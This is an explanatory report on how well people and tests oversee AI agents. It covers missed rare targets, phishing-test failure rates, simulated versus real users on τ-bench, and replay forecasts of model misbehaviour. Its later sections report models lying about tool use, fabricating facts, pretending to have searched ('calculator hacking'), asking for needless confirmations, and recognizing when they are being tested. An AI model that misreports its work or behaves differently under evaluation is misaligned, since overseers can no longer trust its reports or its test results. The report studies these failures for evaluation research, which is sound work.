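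In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. Many ran tests and inspected its output without producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied substantially between tasks while their confidence stayed about the same, so confidence was a poor guide to which tasks they had reviewed well.

### Rare targets

As mentioned in the first section, people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found this in a 2005 experiment in which people searched displays somewhat like airport X-ray images. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that observers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. After many displays without a target, people answer "absent" sooner and need stronger evidence to answer "present", so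 they also tend to raise fewer false alarms.

Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people who looked for tools among everyday objects. Ten of them could not change their answers, and they missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when only 2% did. The other ten could press a key to correct the answer they had just given. Corrections reduced the share of rare tools this group missed from 27% to 10%, so people in the group had noticed many of the tools that they first failed to report.

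Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity doesn't affect misses when people can correct themselves goes a little too far. Even with corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, and an experiment with ten people, each shown 20 rare targets, could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size. But the result matters for permission prompts, where a command usually runs as soon as the user clicks "approve". A short delay might let users correct some of the same mistakes.

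They also doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who spend much longer on each image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal breast-screening work of 14 radiologists. The planted cases had invented names and records, and no radiologist reported recognizing one as a test. The planted cancers raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one laboratory session.

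The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. Radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study and had no patients to treat. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, so low motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic. This is reasonable, but interruptions and time pressure in the clinic could still have contributed. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate in ordinary work is also wide, at about 18%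 to 45%, because it is based on only 50 cancers.

Other studies have found no such effect. Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that radiologists' accuracy in a laboratory did not change with the frequency of disease. But they measured how well the radiologists ranked diseased cases above healthy ones, which can stay the same while readers become more reluctant to report anything. According to Evans and colleagues, a later analysis of the same data found a change in the readers' confidence that fits this explanation. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses of rare lesions among either experts or novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

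Airport screeners detect banned objects better when the objects are more common. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained screeners checked five sets of bags, and only the fourth set contained many banned objects. The screeners detected a larger share of the objects in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

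One kind of target can be rare even when targets overall are common. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone luggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of cases but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often sees agents try to delete files may therefore still miss the first attempt to change a payment account. Game players aren't professional screeners, and some rare items may also have been harder to recognize.

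| Study | Misses when targets were common | Misses when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% (50% of displays) | 30% (1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% (50%) | 31% (2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, with corrections | 4% (50%) | 10% (2%) |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% (50% of cases) | 30% (about 1%) |
| *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* | 8% (item in over 1% of cases) | 73% (item in under 0.15%) |

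Attention may explain part of the pattern. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If the same happens with permission prompts, people could pay less attention when supervising a more reliable agent. Passi and Singh (2026) argue more generally in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the better AI agents work, the more easily users become complacent.

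### Ten phishing emails

For years, companies have tested their staff with simulated phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords or install malicious software. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyzed an unusually large and careful test at UC San Diego Health. The test covered 19,789 employees over eight monthly rounds in 2023 and used ten different emails. An employee failed by clicking the link.

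The failure rate ranged from 1.82% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.80% for one about vacation policy. Even emails on similar subjects had very different failure rates. An email about enrolling for benefits, a personnel matter like vacation policy, fooled 7.62% of recipients.

The hospital system had randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that received none. Those assigned to training saw it only after they clicked on a simulated phishing link. Across the ten emails, their failure rate averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Failure rates for the most and least effective emails differed by 29 points, 17 times as much. The training may have had little effect partly because people barely looked at it, since over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds.

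The average failure rate across all ten emails, weighted by the number of recipients, was about 12.7%, but that figure doesn't describe any of the emails well. The hospital system would have reported 1.8% if it had used only the two emails about passwords and accounts, and 30% if it had used only those about vacation policy and the dress code. An employer that sent the vacation email before a training course and the password email afterwards could report a 94% drop in failures even if the course had no effect.

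An average also doesn't show how the failures were spread across people. Only 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. If everyone had been equally likely to click on a given email, and each click had been independent, about 65% would have clicked at least once. Since 56% isn't far below that, the failures were not confined to a small group of careless employees whom one round of testing could have identified.

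The same caution applies to Anthropic's 13.6%, which is an average over the commands the study used. Subtler commands could have produced a much lower rate, and commands that mentioned deleting customer data could have produced a higher one. The phishing rates can't be used to estimate the size of these differences, because a person can pass a phishing test by ignoring the email, whereas an agent waiting for approval can't continue until the user responds.

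### From half the items to one in thousands

Dangerous actions often make up a far larger share of tests of agent oversight than of real work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of these (39%) went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on each action refused 142 of the 238 overreaching ones they saw (59.7%). Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous prompt in a session, refused it 13.6% of the time.

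Research on rare targets would predict this contrast, but rarity can't explain all of it because the two studies also involved different people and dangers. Yan also had participants judge examples of spending, sending, deleting and access to private information before they started, which may have alerted them to the kinds of action that mattered.

Another group in Yan's study shows that a higher share of dangerous prompts doesn't guarantee better decisions. These participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four categories. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and the average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9. Seven of the 13 actions that the rules covered were overreaching, so the share of dangerous prompts was probably higher than in the first group. Yet participants approved at least 58% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

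If half the items in a test are dangerous, the human miss rate is best treated as an optimistic estimate for a reviewer who sees one dangerous item in thousands. A reviewer who misses 40% of dangers when they are common is unlikely to do better when they are rare, but a low miss rate is much less informative because it may not hold when dangers are rare. Evans and colleagues found a miss rate two and a half times as high in live work, but planted cancers had raised the frequency of cancer there to about 1%. The same factor does not necessarily hold for a reviewer who sees one dangerous prompt in 5,000.

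Such a test can also exaggerate how often people refuse safe actions. Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes research in which observers raised more false alarms when targets appeared in 98% of simulated baggage searches. A developer who relied on a test full of dangerous prompts might therefore expect more protection and more needless refusals than real reviewers would produce.

Planting tests in live work avoids much of this problem, because reviewers keep their usual workload, time pressure and responsibility for the result. Suppose 100 developers each answer 50 permission prompts a day, and one prompt in 1,000 is a harmless plant. Each developer would see a plant about once every 20 working days. In 60 working days, the company would collect about 300 results, enough to estimate a refusal rate near 13.6% to within about four percentage points. If one real prompt in 10,000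 is dangerous, dangerous prompts and plants together would make up about 11 in 10,000. That is far closer to ordinary work than a test in which half the prompts are dangerous.

The planted items would have to vary in kind and difficulty, and the company would have to report the results for each kind separately. Dividing 300 items among ten kinds leaves 30 of each, so the estimate for each kind would be rough. The company should also record how often people refuse ordinary prompts, since someone who became suspicious of everything would do well on the planted items.

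Frequent plants with feedback may change the behavior they measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that adding known targets and telling people whether they had found them reduced misses of rare targets. The benefit depended largely on whether the added targets were the same kind as the ones people later had to find. A company that measures its reviewers with plants and then removes the plants can't assume the measured rate will last.

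Planted items are also a limited remedy for missed dangers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. Developers have less reason to expect a second reader to help with permission prompts if both readers see the same uninformative command. Planted items measure only how well people catch the dangers the company thought to include, so the company must also randomly audit the actions people allowed to find out what else gets through.

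## Simulated customers compared with real ones

Recruiting people to supervise every new version of an agent is slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model play the user instead. The model receives a description of a person and their goal, then writes that person's side of the conversation. In 2026, two research teams had real people do the same tasks as simulated users and compared the results.

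### How τ-bench works

Both teams used τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. One of the shop tasks runs as follows:

1. A language model receives instructions that the agent never sees. It plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts.
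2. The agent receives the shop's policy and 15 tools for its database, seven of which can change it. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei has to choose.
3. The two models exchange messages. The simulated customer reads what the agent writes but not its tool calls.
4. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the only correct final state, in which the bottle's return is the sole change. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

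The policy also requires the customer's confirmation before a return. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can skip this step and still pass, because the final database is the same. Whenever the customer would have agreed, an agent would therefore get the same score whether or not it asked for consent.

They also rewrote each customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible. This makes the scoring reliable but leaves out customers who haven't decided what they want, the ones an agent has the most reason to question.

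### Real people on the same 165 tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 people to play the customers for their 2026 paper, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. A developer who relied on that simulator would expect 22% of tasks to fail, but 36% failed with people. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human-like behavior than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

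The simulated customers also behaved differently. The table compares people with one simulator, OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The last column applies the formula that Zhou and colleagues use to compare a simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

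similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

They average such scores within four areas: communication style, how the customer gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Their User-Sim Index is the mean of those four averages and two other scores. One measures agreement with people's survey ratings of the agent. The other measures calibration, or how closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers match its success rates with real people on tasks of similar difficulty.

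The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100 on the index. When Zhou and colleagues compared the three groups of people with one another, the people scored 92.7. About 42% of the gap comes from communication style, which includes the use of polite phrases and dashes. Style probably has little effect on how often an agent needs permission, so the index is a poor guide for choosing a simulator to test oversight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, yet its calibration error was 0.081, the same as between the groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored higher, at 73.5, but its error was 0.172.

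In one pair of conversations about returning an air purifier, the customer simulated by GPT-4o gave its details in full sentences, later confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns. The human customer took eight turns, began by giving only a name and postcode, and answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was.

In an airline task, the GPT-4o customer asked about a trip from New York to Chicago, and the agent told it that the booking was a round trip between Seattle and Dallas. The simulated customer apologized and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. The person playing the same customer answered a request for confirmation with "No" and then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their findings, so the examples don't show how often a simulated customer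 consents to something a real one would refuse. The statistics on reactions to errors don't show this either, because they count words like "unacceptable" in all of a customer's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

The true gap may be larger than the measured one. The participants were acting out someone else's problem, with no money of their own at stake. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model discard conversations in which people played their roles badly. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject the more confused or uncooperative customers, the remaining ones were easier to imitate.

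Telling a simulator to behave more like a person improved one measure but worsened another. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of its words in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the human 32%, but its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

### Participants in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the simulator. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The rates with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking as the customer were in between. A developer who updated the agent and the simulator together could therefore mistake a 9-point gain caused by the new simulator for an improvement in the agent.

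They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a subset of 18 tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran the full set five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and took three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). The simulated success rate on this subset is therefore 50%. With US participants it was 45.2%. That figure is not comparable with the 67–76% on the full set, because the full set contains a larger share of easy tasks.

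The difference of about 5 points hides larger errors that partly cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues measure them with this formula:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. At the level where the simulated rate was 60%, the agent succeeded in 39.0% of conversations with US participants, a gap of 21 points. If a sixth of the conversations were at that level, the gap would add 3.5 points to the total. At the hardest level, the simulated rate was 0% and the human rate was 30.8%, which would add another 5.1 points with the same share. The total across all six levels is 15.1 points. Reweighting the levels to match real use would not remove these gaps, because the simulated and human success rates differ within each level.

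The gap at the hardest level comes partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. If an agent's true success rate on a task with simulated customers is 20%, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs. The agent would probably have completed some of the tasks at the 0% level in further simulated runs too. The choice of tasks doesn't readily explain the gap at the 60% level, but that level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the gap.

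The simulation matched some groups better than others. Among US participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The difference in success remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because they recruited by both race and dialect, they can't attribute the difference to dialect alone. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

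Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than those with real ones. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 22 of the failures with simulated customers and 11 of those with real ones. They blamed the customer alone for 18 of the failures with simulated customers and 28 of those with real ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's own errors and too little on helping it deal with misunderstandings.

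Newer simulators can do better. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.069 on τ-bench for a small model trained to act as a user, slightly below the 0.081 between the groups of people at Carnegie Mellon. With GPT-5.5 as the customer, the error was 0.188, so a more capable general model isn't necessarily a more realistic customer. A simulator that matches the real success rate can still be unrealistic if different conversations fail. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) tested for this and found that some methods that imitated users well were worse at reproducing the causes of failure.

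### The same scenarios in two test systems

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested how differences between test systems affect the results. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report that each institute built its own software for the same 12 scenarios, such as handling a refund without revealing internal notes about the customer. Each ran three agent models ten times per scenario, with the same model playing the user. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did the whole task correctly and handled all the data safely:

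| Scenarios written by | Agent model | Singapore's system | South Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six results agree to within 5 points, but Model B's rate on Singapore's scenarios differs by 23. The systems had different tools and run limits, so the handling of the simulated user may not have caused this gap.

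However, that handling would matter for an escalation rate. In South Korea's system, the agent reaches the user by calling a tool named `ask_user`, so each question is a separate action that a tester can count. In Singapore's, the agent and user take turns, so a tester would have to decide which of the agent's messages count as requests for a decision.

The simulated user sometimes invented facts. In a flight-booking scenario, one agent said it had paid but couldn't find the reservation, and asked the user for the details. The agent was right to ask, but the simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price, and said the booking was confirmed. Baek and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the simulated user more details about the scenario. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began acting as the assistant, though this didn't seem to affect the scores.

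### Consequences for escalation and autonomy rates

The two τ-bench studies measured task success, so any conclusion about oversight schemes is an inference. The inference is fairly direct for schemes that ask the user for clarification or consent, because those schemes' rates depend on what the user says.

Suppose a scheme lets an agent proceed if it has all the details it needs and otherwise makes it ask the user. If 70% of simulated customers give every detail in their first message but only 40% of real customers do, the share of tasks that need a question doubles from 30% in the test to 60% in use, even though the scheme and the tasks are the same.

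Requests for consent multiply in a similar way. Suppose the user rejects each proposal with probability q, and the agent revises it and asks again until the user agrees. The average number of requests per action is 1/(1 − q). If simulated users reject 2% of proposals and real users reject 20%, the averages are 1.02 and 1.25, so real users would see about 23% more requests than the test predicted.

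Not every simulator errs in this direction. In Seshadri and colleagues' conversations, simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people. A scheme that pauses whenever the user seems unsure might escalate more often in simulation than with people. People can also consent too readily, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved most of the dangerous commands.

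A simulated user may also be a poor guide to how much effort the requests demand. In *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026), 162 people drafted emails, shopped on a website or questioned a chatbot. Each then rated the workload on six scales, including mental demand and frustration, for a total of up to 600 points. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same tasks while playing a human and predicted the ratings.

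The agents' predictions correlated with the human ratings, at up to 0.83, but were far too low for reading and writing tasks. People rated the simplest email task at 288 points on average, and the agents predicted 57. On the website, people found a confusing layout more demanding than a more complicated purchase (201 points against 158), while the agents predicted the reverse (150 against 185). Kuo and colleagues advise against using agents to choose between two different modifications of a task. A developer deciding between a longer permission prompt and a more cluttered one faces that kind of choice. Because permission prompts are mostly text, a test with simulated users could also make frequent prompts seem much less tiring than they are.

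### Finding faults and comparing versions

Developers can reply that they don't need a realistic rate to find faults or to tell which version of an agent is better. There is good evidence that simulations can find faults without one. In one of Singapore's scenarios, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands confidential details about the supplier. Models A and C met only 43–58% of the safety criteria in either institute's system, while Model B met all of them in both. A fault that appears in two independently built systems is worth fixing, even if nobody knows how often real customers would trigger it.

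The evidence on comparing versions is more mixed. The three models rank in the same order in both institutes' columns in the table above. But on South Korea's scenarios, Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's system, while Model A met the most in South Korea's.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested a common way of choosing between agents, in which a simulator plays the customer and a second model grades the conversation. Across 25 agent configurations, the grades produced nearly the same ranking as an automatic check of whether the agent had completed the task (the correlation was 0.94, and 0.93 with a different simulator). But when two configurations' success rates were within 10 percentage points, the grades favored the worse one 31% of the time. More than half of the pairs among the better configurations were that close, so developers choosing between two good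 versions will often face such a pair.

The automatic check also used the simulated conversations, so the high correlation shows that the grading model can recognize success in them. It does not show that real customers would produce the same ranking.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares six simulators with real users, using 351 recorded sessions in which people worked with agents on websites, games and other projects. The simulator whose ranking of agents came closest to the ranking based on real users' reactions was not the one that behaved most like those users. This supports the developers' reply, since a simulator can be useful for ranking agents without being the most realistic. It also means that a good ranking is weak evidence that the simulator's escalation rate is realistic.

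Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in a simulator to see whether existing measures of realism would detect them. None of the four sets they tested detected more than six. The behavioral part of the Carnegie Mellon index detected none, even when the simulated user had instructions to approve broken work or give all its requirements at the start. Either fault could badly distort an escalation rate. Their own measures detected all ten, but they had designed both the measures and the faults.

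Comparisons that use simulated users are especially risky when two oversight schemes differ in how often they ask the user questions. Suppose Scheme A never asks and completes 60% of tasks. Scheme B always asks one question and completes 70% of tasks if the answer is useful and 40% if it isn't. If simulated users give a useful answer 95% of the time, B completes 68.5% of tasks and looks better than A. If real users do so only 60% of the time, B completes 58% and is slightly worse. Before relying on such a comparison, a developer could have people answer a sample of B's questions and measure how often their answers are useful.

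## Replaying real conversations to forecast a model's behaviour

Testers can avoid the unrealistic messages of simulated customers by using a replayed workload, in which they rerun recorded messages from real people with a new model or scheme. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether a simulated workload predicts real use. The researchers replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

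The replays measured misbehaviour by models, not the performance of an oversight scheme. Most of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour are things a model writes, such as harassment or false claims about its work. The kind closest to an escalation is "confirmation hacking", in which a model asks for needless confirmation instead of finishing the task. GPT-5.2 did this in 45.0 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 22.6, and the real rate was 17.6. The forecast was good, but it covers only how often the model itself asks for confirmation. To measure how often a scheme interrupts people, a developer could use a shadow run, which records the scheme's decisions on live traffic without enforcing them.

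### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior and add any to the list.
4. Freeze the grading instructions for each kind, and have a grading model apply them to the new replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
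5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and score the forecast.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes business accounts, the API, Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the main results describe ordinary chat.

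GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replays and the real conversations, so the forecast and measured rates of misbehavior are comparable. But a consistent grading mistake would affect both rates, and the forecast could then match the later measurement even though both were wrong.

Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. For the earlier releases, the team reconstructed what the method would have forecast. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, before the release. It revised them on April 20, after the release, having made the replays more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until April 21, so the team could not have fitted the revised forecasts to those outcomes.

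### The direction of change

Before a release, a developer may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared replays with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which are real conversations chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

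Those percentages are 12 and 7 of 13 changes across three releases. All 13 involve disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, because OpenAI has no difficult prompts for other kinds of misbehavior. Only four come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. Replays were right on all four of those, and the difficult prompts on two.

Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to those prompts, so the test predicted no change at any release. Without those three cases, replays were right in nine of ten and the difficult prompts in seven of ten. For the 14 smaller changes in disallowed content, the difficult prompts did slightly better, with nine correct predictions to the replays' eight. Replays probably have an advantage on large changes, which matter most, but 13 cases are too few to say how big it is.

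### The size of the rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. Of 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 presented information as true while its reasoning indicated otherwise in 322, but mentioned being tested in only 2. A forecaster who assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would get most of that pattern right. The replay forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the published GPT-5.4 rates, and the unchanged GPT-5.2 rates have a correlation of about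 0.87. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

The registered test compared the two methods with a formula that penalizes a forecast more when it makes the outcome more surprising:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number that the grader flagged. Williams and colleagues averaged the loss over all kinds of misbehavior, where a lower average is better. They did the analysis three times, as the forecasts and data changed:

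| Forecasts | Better than unchanged rates | p-value | Better than difficult prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 kinds | 0.64 | 7 of 9 kinds | 0.13 |
| April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if replays were no better. Replays did not show a clear overall gain over assuming that rates stay the same at any stage. The corrections fixed two mistakes that had favored replays, including a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2. Because the team found these mistakes after seeing the outcomes, it does not treat replays' final advantage over the difficult prompts as confirmed.

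A few common behaviors had a large effect on the average. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate. But they also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but these rose instead. Without that one category, the average would have favored the replays.

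The replay forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. However, a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change that much.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. A developer who trusted the replays would have concluded that the problem had almost disappeared, when it had more than tripled. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replays, it was based on three or so cases, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 4.4 per 100,000, only about three times the forecast.

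### Rare and unfamiliar failures

OpenAI says that replays on this scale can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Red teams and deliberately difficult prompts are still needed to find such failures, just as testing an oversight scheme requires more dangerous actions than occur in ordinary work.

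Replays can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the replays would have discovered it before release. The same kind of search found nothing new in real GPT-5.4 conversations. The team concludes that no new kind of misbehavior occurred more than about 2.9 times in 100,000, assuming that its search finds anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The calculator hacking result is weak evidence for that assumption, because it is only one case and a fairly easy one, being the most frequent misbehavior in the data.

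### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the replay software than in the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Write A for its rate in replays of old GPT-5.2 conversations, B for its rate in replays of its own conversations, and C for its rate in real use. Then

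A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

A/C is the forecast's total error. A/B is the error from using old conversations, because both replays use the same model and software. B/C is the error from the simulated environment, because both rates come from GPT-5.4's own conversations. If A/B is 2 and B/C is 0.5, then A/C is 1, and the forecast is correct only because the two errors happen to cancel.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Reweighting the old conversations to match the new ones could not have corrected an error caused by the environment.

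Williams and colleagues suspect that the largest errors arose mainly because software generated replies differently from the real ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since addressed. If so, these errors would be easier to fix than errors caused by changes in users' habits. But the study reports no forecasts from the repaired software that were scored after a release, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

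A developer can check the environment before a release by replaying the current model and comparing the replayed rates with its real ones. A replay of GPT-5.2 put harassment at 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4. But the same method would make the forecast for help with non-violent crime less accurate, lowering it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4. The environment apparently distorts different models in different ways, so the check is better for finding problems than for correcting forecasts.

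Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which they had not done in their own forecasts.

### Recognizing a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in real use. This ability or tendency is test recognition, also called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2 in real conversations, replays and six groups of traditional tests:

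| Measure | Real traffic | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the whole record and decided whether it came from a test. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people doing school assignments or informally trying out the model.

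The nearly equal results for replays and real traffic are reassuring but unsurprising. Everything in a replay except the last reply comes from a real conversation, so a detector has few differences to pick up. But the forecast for calculator hacking shows that even when the conversation is realistic, the model can respond differently than it would in the product.

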